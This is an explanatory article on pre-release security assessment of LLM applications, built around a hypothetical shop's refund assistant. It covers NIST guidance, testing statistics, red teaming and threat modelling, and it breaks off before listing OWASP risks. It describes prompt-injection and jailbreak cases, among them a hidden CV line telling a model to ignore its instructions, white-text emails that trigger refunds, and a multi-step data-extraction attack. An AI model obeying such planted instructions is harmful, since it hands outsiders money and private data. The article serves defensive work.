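# Security assessment of LLM applications before release, as part of a secure software development lifecycle

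## Background: secure development and what a language model changes

In a security assessment before release, a software team tries to find out how an attacker could abuse a new version of its product, and how much damage would follow, while there is still time to change it. Software teams have done this for decades. A large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next, makes the assessment harder because an attacker can change what the product does by writing to it in plain English. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the output. The term also covers the instructions, documents and tools around the model.

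An online shop might build a customer-support assistant that reads customers' emails, searches an index of the shop's help-centre articles, looks up orders, and can issue refunds up to a limit set by the shop. Most of the assistant is ordinary software, but anyone with an email address can send text to the model, and the model's output can trigger a refund.

### The secure software development lifecycle

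*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a software development lifecycle (SDLC) as a formal or informal method for designing, creating and maintaining software. There are many versions. Waterfall teams finish one stage before starting the next, agile teams work in short repeated rounds, and DevOps teams combine writing the software with running it. The stages vary less than these names suggest. A NIST diagram for another set of draft guidelines from 2025 shows them in a ring: plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy, operate.

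Few of these methods cover security in any detail, so a team has to add it. A secure SDLC includes security tasks at every stage. The shop's team would write security requirements while planning the assistant, look for ways to abuse the design before building it, review and test the code, and give people a way to report problems after launch. Booth and colleagues give three reasons for doing this work: fewer vulnerabilities reach users, those that do cause less harm, and the team learns what caused them and stops repeating it. They use "vulnerability" broadly, to cover coding errors, bad security settings, out-of-date risk analysis and "incorrect trust assumptions". The last of these describes the typical fault of an LLM application fairly well.

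Booth and colleagues also hold that the earlier a team deals with security, the less it generally spends for the same level of protection. They state this as a principle, without figures, but the shop's case illustrates it. If someone asks during planning who may trigger a refund, the team can settle it in a meeting. If the question first comes up after launch, the team may have to rebuild the link between the assistant and the payment system while customers are using it. Practitioners call dealing with security earlier "shifting left", after a timeline that runs from left to right. Some faults appear only when the model, the instructions and the tools run together, so a team can think through security early but has to leave some of the testing until then.

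Much of the early checking happens in the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and delivers the software each time it changes. If a developer at the shop edits the refund code and breaks the limit, a test fails within minutes and the pipeline blocks the change. Developers only have to write the test once, and it runs on every change after that. Pipelines work best on questions that have a definite right answer, but an LLM application raises many questions without one.

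### NIST's framework and its AI profile

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a common list of practices for all this, which private organisations may use voluntarily. NIST circulated a first draft in June 2019 and published version 1.1 in February 2022, drawing on existing guidance from industry bodies and from OWASP, a non-profit that works on application security. The project page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, sorts the practices into four groups:

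- **Prepare the Organization (PO).** Get people, processes and technology ready. The shop decides who answers for the assistant's security and trains its developers in the relevant attacks.
- **Protect the Software (PS).** Keep outsiders, and insiders without permission, from reading or altering the software's components.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW).** Design, write, review and test the software so that a release has as few vulnerabilities as possible. Most assessment before release belongs here.
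- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV).** Find what got through, fix it, and prevent similar faults.

Each practice is divided into numbered tasks. For example, PW.8 covers testing running code, and PW.8.2 covers scoping the tests, performing them and recording the results. The tasks describe outcomes and leave the method open. NIST states explicitly that organisations choose from the list according to risk, cost, feasibility and applicability, rather than using it as a checklist. Two companies can therefore both follow the SSDF and do very different amounts of testing, so a customer learns little from a supplier's statement alone that it follows the framework.

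In July 2024 NIST published an AI supplement, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024), which has the number SP 800-218A. (A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a very large general-purpose model that could also help someone do serious harm.) The supplement keeps the structure of version 1.1, adds some tasks, and attaches AI-specific recommendations to many of the existing ones. NIST calls such a supplement a community profile, and it works only alongside the main framework.

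The profile is written for three audiences: model producers, who develop the models; system producers, who build software on them; and acquirers, who buy products or services that contain such software. The shop in the example is a system producer, and the company whose model it uses is the model producer. If the shop had bought a finished assistant from a vendor, it would be an acquirer. Because one product can involve all three, Booth and colleagues suggest that an acquirer draw up an agreement on who performs each task and how each party will attest to having done so.

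Every task also has a priority. A High task is critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks, a Medium task directly supports that security, and a Low task is useful but generally no more important than most others. Looking for threats in the design and testing the running software are High, defining the criteria for security checks is Medium, and archiving each release is Low.

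A team like the shop's should read these ratings with some care, because they are based on model development. Several of the High tasks involve protecting a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) or checking training data for tampering. A shop that uses somebody else's model over the internet has no weights to protect. But criteria for security checks may well matter more to the shop than their Medium rating suggests. Booth and colleagues intend the ratings only as a starting point from which organisations set their own.

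Other parts of the profile apply directly to a system producer. Booth and colleagues recommend testing an acquired model thoroughly before using it, and logging, analysing and validating all its inputs and outputs. They also advise designers to consider checking that a model does not make significant security decisions on a critical path without a human involved. Deciding whether a stranger's email justifies a refund is close to such a decision.

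The profile covers data sourcing, design, training, evaluation and the integration of models into other software, but not deployment or operation. It addresses only cybersecurity and leaves privacy, bias and intellectual property to other NIST guidance. Its recommendations on responding to vulnerabilities overlap slightly with operation, since they include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. A shop that followed the profile would still need other guidance on how to store the payment system's credentials on live servers and who should watch the logs at night.

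NIST announced a draft of version 1.2 of the main framework on 17 December 2025, in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025). The draft responds to Executive Order 14306 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. It adds two practices, PO.6 on continuously improving security processes and PS.4 on making software updates robust and reliable, preferably with customers in control of them. NIST slides gave 31 March 2026 as the date for the final text, but the project page, updated on 13 April 2026, still presented version 1.1 as the defined version, with no final 1.2. The AI profile also builds on 1.1. A contract that refers to the SSDF would be clearer if it named the version.

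### The parts of an LLM application

Suppose a customer emails the shop to say that a kettle arrived broken. Ordinary code receives the email and searches the help-centre index for related passages, such as the article on returns. The code then assembles one long text, called the prompt. It starts with the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions, which tell the model to be polite, check the order and offer a refund for damaged goods. The retrieved passages and the customer's email follow. The model receives the prompt and produces text in response.

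The model's text may be a reply to the customer or a request, in an agreed format, to use a tool, which is a function such as "look up order" that the surrounding code runs. The code runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model may then output a request for a refund. If the code accepts it, the payment system issues the refund, and a last call to the model produces the reply. The model only produces text, and the surrounding code acts on it.

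*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of an LLM application into three layers by how predictable they are and how well ordinary software tests work on them.

| Layer | In the support assistant | How far ordinary tests reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System shell | Code that receives emails, runs lookups and refunds, and retries failed calls | All the way: the code has a specification, and a test can compare results with it |
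| Prompt orchestration | Code that joins the system prompt, help-centre passages and email into one prompt | Partly: a test can check the logic, but the quality of the text needs judgement |
| Inference core | The model and the settings that govern how it picks its words | Hardly: testers need repeated trials and statistics |

The scheme rests on an argument about architecture rather than on experiments, though Ma and colleagues point to several widely used development frameworks that divide the work in much the same way. It is useful in practice because it keeps a team from discarding old tests that are still valid, such as one checking that the refund function rejects an amount above the limit. But the layers affect one another, so a team that tests each layer alone may miss some faults. For example, a formatting error in the shell can produce a wrong prompt and so cause strange output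 even when the model is working correctly.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The model receives the kettle email and the shop's instructions as one stream of text. In the AI profile, Booth and colleagues call the blurred line between code and data a unique challenge of the field. Older software had a similar problem, which developers solved. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

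In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. An LLM computes the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Nothing in that computation marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers who put their own instructions and a stranger's text into one prompt, then trust the output as if the model kept the two separate, have made the kind of incorrect trust assumption that counts as a vulnerability.

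Prompt injection is input text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. David C's example is a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the tool and only writes a document that it later processes. The shop's team could test for this harmlessly by sending its assistant an email about a kettle, with a line at the bottom asking it to sign its reply "Captain Kettle". A reply signed that way would show that a stranger can give instructions to the assistant, which has a tool for issuing refunds.

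David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. This judgement is based on how current models process text, and a model that had a real internal boundary between instructions and data would weaken it. Existing defences lower the odds of a successful attack. Developers can mark outside text as data, try to detect attacks, or train models to give the application's instructions precedence. Blocking known phrases is the weakest approach, since an attacker can reword the same request endlessly.

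David C therefore recommends designing the application on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person. One simple rule, taken from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. For example, a model that processes email from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools. The shop's assistant, as described, comes close to breaking this rule. It is acceptable only if a refund request from the model gets no further than the customer's own request would have, so ordinary code has to check whose order it is and how large the refund is. If an application cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that it may not be a good use for an LLM.

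A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although people often confuse the terms. It is input that makes a model produce output its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, a model trained never to swear might politely refuse when a user asks it to swear, but swear when the user then asks for a scene in a play about a foul-mouthed parrot. In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output and is trying to get around the developer's rule. In an indirect injection, the user may be innocent, and the attacker gains control over the application. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats prompt injection and misuse as separate categories, according to a summary by the OECD.

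The distinction affects what the shop should worry about. A jailbroken assistant might write something embarrassing that ends up on social media, while an assistant compromised by prompt injection might pay out refunds or reveal another customer's order. The techniques overlap, because an attacker can put a jailbreak inside an email, so a team needs to consider the consequences of each attack as well as the technique.

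### Why outputs vary, and why patches are hard

Traditional software usually gives the same output for the same input. An LLM assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software that runs it commonly picks at random among the likely ones, so two runs on the same email can produce different replies, both of which may be fine. Ma and colleagues add that the output depends on the earlier conversation, outside documents and the model version, and that small changes in any of these can shift it noticeably.

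Comparing an actual result with an expected one, the usual way to test software, no longer works under these conditions. Ma and colleagues suggest testing for consistent behaviour instead. In one of their examples, a tester words a programming request in 100 equivalent ways and expects working code at least 95% of the time. That threshold makes sense for quality but is less suitable for security, because an attacker can look for the wordings that fail, which may be up to 5% of them.

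Suppose a particular malicious email has a 1 in 50 chance of working on the shop's assistant each time it is sent, and that the attempts are independent. A tester who tries it once will see nothing wrong 98% of the time. An attacker who sends it n times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 64% for 50 emails. Sending 50 emails takes almost no effort, so unless the shop notices the failed attempts, an attacker will probably find a flaw that a single test would almost certainly miss.

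Faults in a model's behaviour are also harder to repair than faults in ordinary code. When a refund function accepts a negative amount, a developer finds the faulty line, changes it, and adds a test to catch the fault if it returns. A model's behaviour comes from training and is spread across its weights, so there is no single line to change, and Booth and colleagues note that some models are so complex that thorough inspection is difficult. The model producer can train the model further, but that takes time and money and may change other behaviour. Booth and colleagues therefore advise organisations to weigh the cost of rebuilding a model when they respond to a vulnerability, to set criteria for when to return to an earlier version, and to consider being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means.

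The shop usually cannot retrain the model. It can reword the system prompt, filter inputs and outputs, switch to another model, or remove tools. Rewording and filtering may make a given attack succeed less often, but they do not rule out variants of it, and a new model brings behaviour that nobody at the shop has tested. Limits in the surrounding code are more reliable. If the refund function itself refuses any amount above the limit and any order that does not belong to the sender, those checks hold whatever text the model produces. They do not stop a customer from falsely claiming that a kettle is broken to get a refund within the limit on their own order.

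## What counts as a security assessment of an LLM application

Before releasing the support assistant, the shop might send 500 known jailbreaks to the model, or pay a consultant to spend a week trying to get refunds out of the system. People call both of these security assessments, and many would call both red teaming, but the first tests only the model, while the second tests the whole system. A team that doesn't decide what it needs to test can end up with a long report about something other than the product it is about to release.

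A pre-release security assessment is all the work a team does, before it releases a version of an LLM application, to find out how someone could attack that version, what they could make it do and who would be harmed. It covers the whole application, including its code, system prompt, model version, settings, help-centre index and tools. The team produces a written record of what it examined, what it found and what it left out.

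A security assessment needs a record that developers can use. In task PW.8.2, Booth and colleagues ask teams to put every issue they discover, with a recommended fix, into the system where developers track their work. Trying prompts for an afternoon and posting a few screenshots in a chat channel may be a good start, but nobody can act on the screenshots a month later. Testing is also only part of an assessment. In OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a team first defines its objectives and scope, studies the system, identifies threats and designs attack scenarios, then runs the tests and assesses the risk.

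### The model and the application

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) divides them into models and systems, where a system is a model built into an app with other software around it. One system processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the server to send requests to the company's internal network. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw, which the service's developers fixed by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

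The opposite mistake is to assume that a weakness found in the model matters in the application. Someone may talk the shop's model into writing a malicious script, but if the assistant has no tool that runs scripts, it only emails the text to the person who asked for it. With such a tool, the same weakness could be serious. In one of Microsoft's operations, testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions, then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The attack needed all of these steps, and only a test of the whole system could show that they worked in combination.

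In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can be vulnerable even if each part is secure on its own, and that the right controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. The shop depends on such controls because it cannot make its model immune to prompt injection. It can still use the model producer's test results, mostly to decide where to look for vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues note, for example, that a small model may not understand text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

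### Security and safety

Bullwinkel and colleagues count data theft, data tampering and stolen credentials as security impacts, and illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, as safety impacts. A problem is usually one of security if a tester can name an attacker, something of value that the attacker takes or damages, and a permission rule that the attacker bypasses. A safety failure may have no attacker. For example, one of Microsoft's case studies examines how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately tries to extract it.

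The two kinds of problem also produce different evidence. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a tester who finds a prompt that yields harmful text often doesn't know why it worked or how likely it is to work again, and people may disagree about whether the text is harmful. Traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate. Prompt injection falls between the two. A wrongly paid refund is clearly a loss, but the tester may be just as unsure why the attack works and how often.

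Many products need both kinds of assessment, and the same people may do both. Keeping the findings separate is useful because a stolen refund is likely to be fixed with a check in the code, and a rude reply with a change to the prompt, the filter or the model.

### Finding flaws and showing that requirements are met

Practice PW.8 in the NIST profile is titled "Test Executable Code to Identify Vulnerabilities and Verify Compliance with Security Requirements". Identifying vulnerabilities and verifying compliance require different evidence. A single refund to the wrong person proves that the assistant has a flaw if the tester can reproduce it. To show that the assistant never pays the wrong person, the team needs evidence that also covers all the emails it did not try.

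Checking that ordinary code meets a security requirement is often manageable. If the requirement is that no refund exceeds £50, a developer can read the refund function, test it at £50 and £50.01, and be close to certain that it complies. If the requirement is that the model ignore instructions in customers' emails, there is no such function to read, so the team has to judge from a sample of the model's responses.

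Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures supports a low failure rate. If each test email independently has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n emails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance falls below 5% at 299 emails, so seeing no failures would be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If p is 0.1%, a team could send 520 emails, as many as there are requests in AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, and still see no failures 59% of the time.

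Kaur's own measure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a team thinks failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. A run of 520 trials with no failures is 0.77 times as likely under the worse rate as under the better one, so it lowers the team's belief in the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same run would lower that belief to about 7%. Clean results are therefore useful evidence about common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones. The shop has reason to worry about rare failures because an attacker will not pick emails at random.

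A team can strengthen a clean result by using tests that better distinguish weak systems from strong ones, as well as by running more tests. Kaur gives an illustrative campaign that breaks a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If this campaign fails once to break a system, that result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. When a campaign that breaks weak and strong systems equally often fails, the result is uninformative, however high the campaign's success rate. This is a good argument for skilled testers, although a team will rarely know either percentage for the testers it hires.

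### The forms of testing

Under task PW.8.1, a team decides whether to test the running code and, if so, how. For AI models, Booth and colleagues list unit testing, integration testing, penetration testing, red teaming, use case testing and adversarial testing. They don't explain these terms, some of which overlap. Adversarial testing means any test with hostile input, so it includes much of penetration testing and red teaming. Scanners and benchmarks are also common enough to belong on the list. A scanner sends many prepared or generated attacks and scores the responses, while a benchmark runs a fixed set of questions so that people can compare models.

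The table describes each form as teams commonly use it. The durations are rough, and red teaming has its security meaning here.

| Form | Scope | Tester's knowledge | Duration | Output | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit test | One function, such as the refund check | Full access to the code | Seconds | Pass or fail | Faults between parts; the model |
| Integration test | Several parts working together | Full access to the code | Minutes | Pass or fail | Inputs nobody thought of |
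| Use-case test | A customer's task from start to finish | The requirements | Hours or days | Tasks that went right or wrong | People who lie or attack |
| Adversarial test | A part or the whole, given hostile input | Anything from none to full | Minutes to days | Inputs that caused a failure | Attacks outside the chosen set |
| Scan | The model or application, through its inputs | Usually only inputs and outputs | Minutes or hours | Scored responses | Flaws peculiar to this application; wrong scores |
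| Benchmark | Usually the model alone | Usually only inputs and outputs | Hours | A score to compare with other models | The application; rare failures |
| Penetration test | The application, within agreed limits | By agreement, from none to full | Days or weeks | Demonstrated vulnerabilities, with steps to repeat them | Whatever the limits or the time excluded |
| Red teaming | Any permitted route to one goal | What the attacker would know | Weeks or months | The route taken, and whether anyone noticed | Flaws that were not on the route |

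The low-effort forms at the top can do more for an LLM application than people expect. For an integration test, a developer at the shop can replace the model with a few lines of code that always request a £5,000 refund on somebody else's order. If the surrounding code refuses, the team has shown, without having to find a working injection, that this request fails even when an attacker controls the model completely. The test doesn't cover requests that the code would accept, such as a £30 refund on the sender's own order, so the team has to test those with the real model.

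Benchmarks make it easy to compare two models, which helps when the shop is choosing one, but they are weakest where the details of the product matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark measures only kinds of harm that somebody has already described, and that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system, because the risk depends on where people use it. The makers of a public benchmark could not have known that this shop's assistant issues refunds.

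### Two meanings of red teaming

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations the red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using such teams to attack classified computer systems. These teams kept the war-gaming habit of planning as a particular opponent would.

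Security teams still use the term this way. A red team hired by the shop might aim to get £10,000 out of the payment system, and might do so by sending a fake invoice to an employee without interacting with the assistant. *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), by the testing firm 7ASecurity, draws the usual contrast between a penetration test, which looks for every possible vulnerability, and red teaming, which simulates a targeted attack to test whether the defenders detect it and respond.

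When AI teams say "red teaming", they usually mean something close to probing a model for bad output. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview written at the bank Capital One, describes red teaming as proactively attacking LLMs to identify their vulnerabilities. An attack typically succeeds if the response contains something harmful, as judged by a keyword list, a trained classifier or another LLM. AI red teams often aim for breadth, whereas a security red team is content with one route that works. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), AI red teaming lacks a coherent theory, but its practitioners seem mainly to want a full view of a system's "harm surface".

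The broad meaning of "red teaming" has spread to security bodies as well. OWASP has a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* that covers security, safety and robustness together. The NIST profile's glossary, following a 2023 executive order, defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Nearly every row of the table would meet that definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that automated methods have blurred the line between red teaming and benchmarking, and separates exercises that measure a success rate from those that only produce examples of bad behaviour. A company that orders "a red team exercise" could reasonably receive a percentage, a set of offensive replies or a demonstrated theft of £10,000, so the contract should describe the work as well as name it.

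Sinha and colleagues used an earlier systematic review to compare the stages of work reported in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the host beforehand, scanning, or analysing vulnerabilities in the ordinary software. Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since Microsoft's team, for example, does both kinds of work. Still, an organisation that hires testers from only one of these fields should ask what they normally leave out.

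### The charge of security theatre

The term "red teaming" is loose enough to make weak testing sound thorough. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and several models at the hacker conference DEF CON, and surveyed the research literature. They found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success. Goals ranged from specific national security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general. Some testers working under time limits kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. The public could see specific examples of the findings in only half of the cases. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience.

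*Security practices in AI development* (2025) also objects that red teaming is too adjustable, because a company can choose threats that suit its own idea of safety and then point to the exercise whenever someone raises a concern. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) criticizes teams for concentrating on risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming merely performative unless someone tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes.

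Most replies to the critique accept its diagnosis and try to supply what is missing. Feffer and two co-authors later joined Sinha and Grimes in proposing that AI red teaming be treated as a branch of cyber red teaming. Cyber teams already agree rules of engagement with their host, which set the scope, the attacker to imitate, the legal protection for testers and how to disclose results. Bullwinkel and colleagues, answering the sceptics from experience, advise teams to start with the damage that could occur in the real world and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. This makes it harder to spend time collecting failures that are easy to find but harmless.

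Some researchers object that AI differs so much from other software that borrowed rules would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest path, whether it runs through a model or through ordinary code. This answer seems right for the shop, because ordinary code controls access to its money. It is less convincing for a developer studying how a chatbot affects lonely users, because there may be no attacker to imitate.

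Feffer and colleagues also list questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, and the shop could answer the most important ones on a page. Two testers will have five days to attack the release candidate with its real refund limit in place. They will act as outsiders with an email account and no inside knowledge, and they will succeed if they obtain a refund they are not owed or another customer's data. The page should also name who reads the report and who fixes the faults. Separately, the team should decide which results would stop the release before it sees any results.

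Once the shop has that page, it has answered most of the criticism, which concerns public claims more than private work. Feffer and colleagues allow that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors. The replies to the criticism are weaker on whether red teaming works. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe what Microsoft's team found but don't estimate what it missed, and Sinha and colleagues argue from the record of cyber red teaming without testing their proposal on AI systems. Agreed scope and criteria make clear what an exercise covered, but they don't ensure that it was thorough.

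### Four hard cases

Suppose a customer jailbreaks the assistant and receives a string of insults about the shop's competitors. The reply goes only to that customer, and no order, refund or personal data is involved. This is a safety finding, not a security finding. If damage to the shop's reputation were enough to make it a security finding, every embarrassing reply would be a security flaw and the category would lose its use. The shop may still decide to delay the release over it. Its severity is easy to overrate because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes, testers tend to stop a red team exercise once harmful content appears, without asking what anyone could do with it. It would become a security finding if the customer could make the assistant send those insults to other customers, because an outsider would then control messages sent in the shop's name.

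A leaked system prompt is harder to classify because the classification depends on what the prompt contains. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and holds that disclosure is not the real risk. If the shop's prompt only tells the model to be polite and check the order number, the leak is worth a note at most. If it contains the password to the payment system, the leak is a security finding, and the remedy is to change the password and move it out of the prompt. If the prompt says "never refund more than £50" and no code enforces the limit, the security finding is the missing check, which would be a finding even if nobody ever saw the prompt.

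OWASP's 2026 list broadens this category and renames it hidden context exposure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and the training company SecureFlag. The category now covers everything the application gives the model that the user can't see, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions. SecureFlag says exposure matters for security when it reveals secrets, trust boundaries or other details that materially increase what an attacker can do. A leaked description of the shop's refund tool would probably count if it showed an attacker how to phrase a request that the code accepts. The team could test this by using the description to write such a request.

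In another test, a customer whose kettle really did arrive broken writes two days after the deadline for returns. The email is polite and moving, and the assistant grants the refund against the shop's policy. This is a failure to follow a business rule rather than a security finding, because there is no attacker and no deception. Use-case testing should catch it, though some shops would be happy to leave it alone. A security tester should still investigate, because the same weakness would probably let someone get a refund with an invented story. The tester should send a false story and, if that also produces a refund, record a security finding that the application grants refunds based on claims nobody checks.

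Finally, someone sends an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to approve a refund that the sender is not owed, and the assistant pays. This is a security finding by any of the definitions above, because an outsider has taken money by giving an order that the application treated as the shop's own. It is still a finding if the refund is only £5 or the trick works once in 50 attempts, although both affect how urgent it is. If the model follows the hidden line and requests the refund but the code blocks it, the tester should record that the injection worked on the model and that the application stopped it. The shop then knows that the check in the code is the only thing protecting the money.

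## Threat modelling, design review and checks on models and data

A check in the refund code can stop hidden instructions in an email from triggering an improper refund, but only if someone thought to require it. Teams work out which checks to require by writing a threat model, which describes what they want to protect, who might attack it, by which paths, and what should stop them. This is task PW.1.1 in the NIST profile, where Booth and colleagues recommend including threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, prompts that overload the service, and tampering with components bought from suppliers.

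The threat model for the support assistant needs only a few pages, and the shop's team can write it from a diagram of the planned system before any code exists.

### Assets, entry points and trust boundaries

The team starts by listing the assets, which are the things an attacker would want to take or damage. These are refund money; customers' names, addresses and orders; the passwords that the assistant's code uses to reach the payment system; the shop's reputation; and the service itself, which costs money every time the model reads or writes text. It helps to put a rough sum on each. With a limit of £50 per refund, a thousand successful emails would still cost the shop £50,000, so the design also needs a limit on the daily total.

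An entry point is any place where somebody else's text or files get into the system. Customers' emails are an obvious one, but others are easier to miss. If customers can write a gift message at checkout, the order lookup may return that message to the model along with the rest of the order. If the help-centre index includes comments on articles, anyone who posts a comment can get text into the model's input.

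*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and examines how design choices affect the security of LLM systems. These choices include where the text in the prompt comes from, which resources the model can reach, whether it keeps learning from new data, and which software libraries it depends on. A team can turn each choice into a question about its own diagram. For the shop, asking where the prompt's text comes from should identify the gift messages as one source.

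A trust boundary is where data passes between parts of a system with different owners or privileges. The team can't draw one inside the prompt, because instructions and email form a single stream there. It has to draw the boundary around the whole model call and treat the output as if the least trusted author of any text in the prompt had written it.

### Paths and requirements

For each path from an entry point to an asset, the team writes a requirement that would block it. The £500 daily limit in the table is a figure the shop would choose for itself.

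| Attacker's goal | Path | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refund the sender is not owed | Email → model → refund tool | No text in an email can cause a refund without a check outside the model that the order is on the sender's account and still qualifies |
| Many small refunds | Repeated emails → model → refund tool | Code refuses any refund that takes an order's total above the price paid, or the day's automatic refunds above £500 |
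| Another customer's address | Email → model → order lookup → reply | The lookup returns only orders on the sender's account, whatever order number the model supplies |
| Control over another customer's conversation | Comment under an article → index → prompt | No prompt contains text from any customer except the one whose email it answers |
| Scam emails in the shop's name | Email → model → reply | Replies go only to the address on the account, with no images and no links outside the shop's own site |
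| A huge bill or a stalled service | Floods of long emails → model | Code limits the length of each email and the model calls it can trigger, and passes emails to staff once the day's budget runs out |
| Tampering with a downloaded part | Model file or library → build | The build accepts only files that match the fingerprints on record |

A requirement is testable if the team can say in advance what result would violate it. "The assistant must resist prompt injection" is not testable, because nobody has said whether one successful injection in 10,000 emails would violate it. The first requirement in the table is testable because any refund that goes through without the check violates it. The team can test this requirement with an integration test that uses a stand-in for the model.

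A customer can lie about a broken kettle without breaking any of these requirements. The team should still record this attack path, along with the name of the person who accepts the loss or pays for a remedy, such as asking for a photograph. Under practice PW.1, a team should justify any decision to relax or waive a security requirement, and a written threat model is a sensible place to keep that justification.

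### Design choices that remove paths

Suppose the refund tool lets the model supply an order number, an amount and a bank account. An attacker who controls the model's output could send money to any account. The team could prevent this by building a tool that accepts only an order number, calculates the amount in code and pays the card that the customer used. The model then cannot choose another account, and a developer can confirm this by reading one function. Testing the original tool with hundreds of emails would not give the same assurance, because the tests could miss an attack that rarely succeeds.

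OWASP calls the underlying fault excessive agency. According to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026), OWASP attributes it mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and advises teams to minimise the tools an LLM agent can use and each tool's functions and permissions. The shop's assistant would have too much functionality if its order tool could also change delivery addresses, and too many permissions if its database login could read every customer's record. It would have too much autonomy if it could pay large refunds without human review.

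Narrow tools also help with forged emails. Anyone can fake the sender's address on an email, so a matching address doesn't prove that the customer wrote it. If replies go only to the address on the account and refunds only to the original card, a forger gets neither the data nor the money. They could still cause a nuisance by triggering refunds that customers never requested, so the shop may want customers to log in to confirm a refund.

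For larger refunds, the team can have an employee decide whether to pay. The employee should see the original email and the order record, not just the model's summary, which the attacker may also have influenced. Reviewing 200 requests a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, and the employee would probably stop reading closely. The shop would therefore do better to require approval only for the few refunds that could seriously hurt it.

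A third choice is to keep untrusted text away from the tools. One model call, with no access to tools, reads the email and fills in a short form with an order number and one of six reasons for writing. Code rejects any form with other content. A second part of the application, which has access to the tools, receives only the form. An attacker can still make the first call pick the wrong reason, but can't pass a sentence of instructions to the second part. The separation fails if someone later adds a free-text "notes" field to the form. Using a fixed form also makes the assistant less flexible, since a customer whose problem doesn't fit any of the six reasons will have to wait for a person.

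### What the attack catalogues add

A team working only from its own diagram will miss attacks it has never heard of, and catalogues of known attacks help fill the gaps. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is a short list of risks aimed largely at developers. According to SC Media, the ten in the August 2026 edition are, in order:

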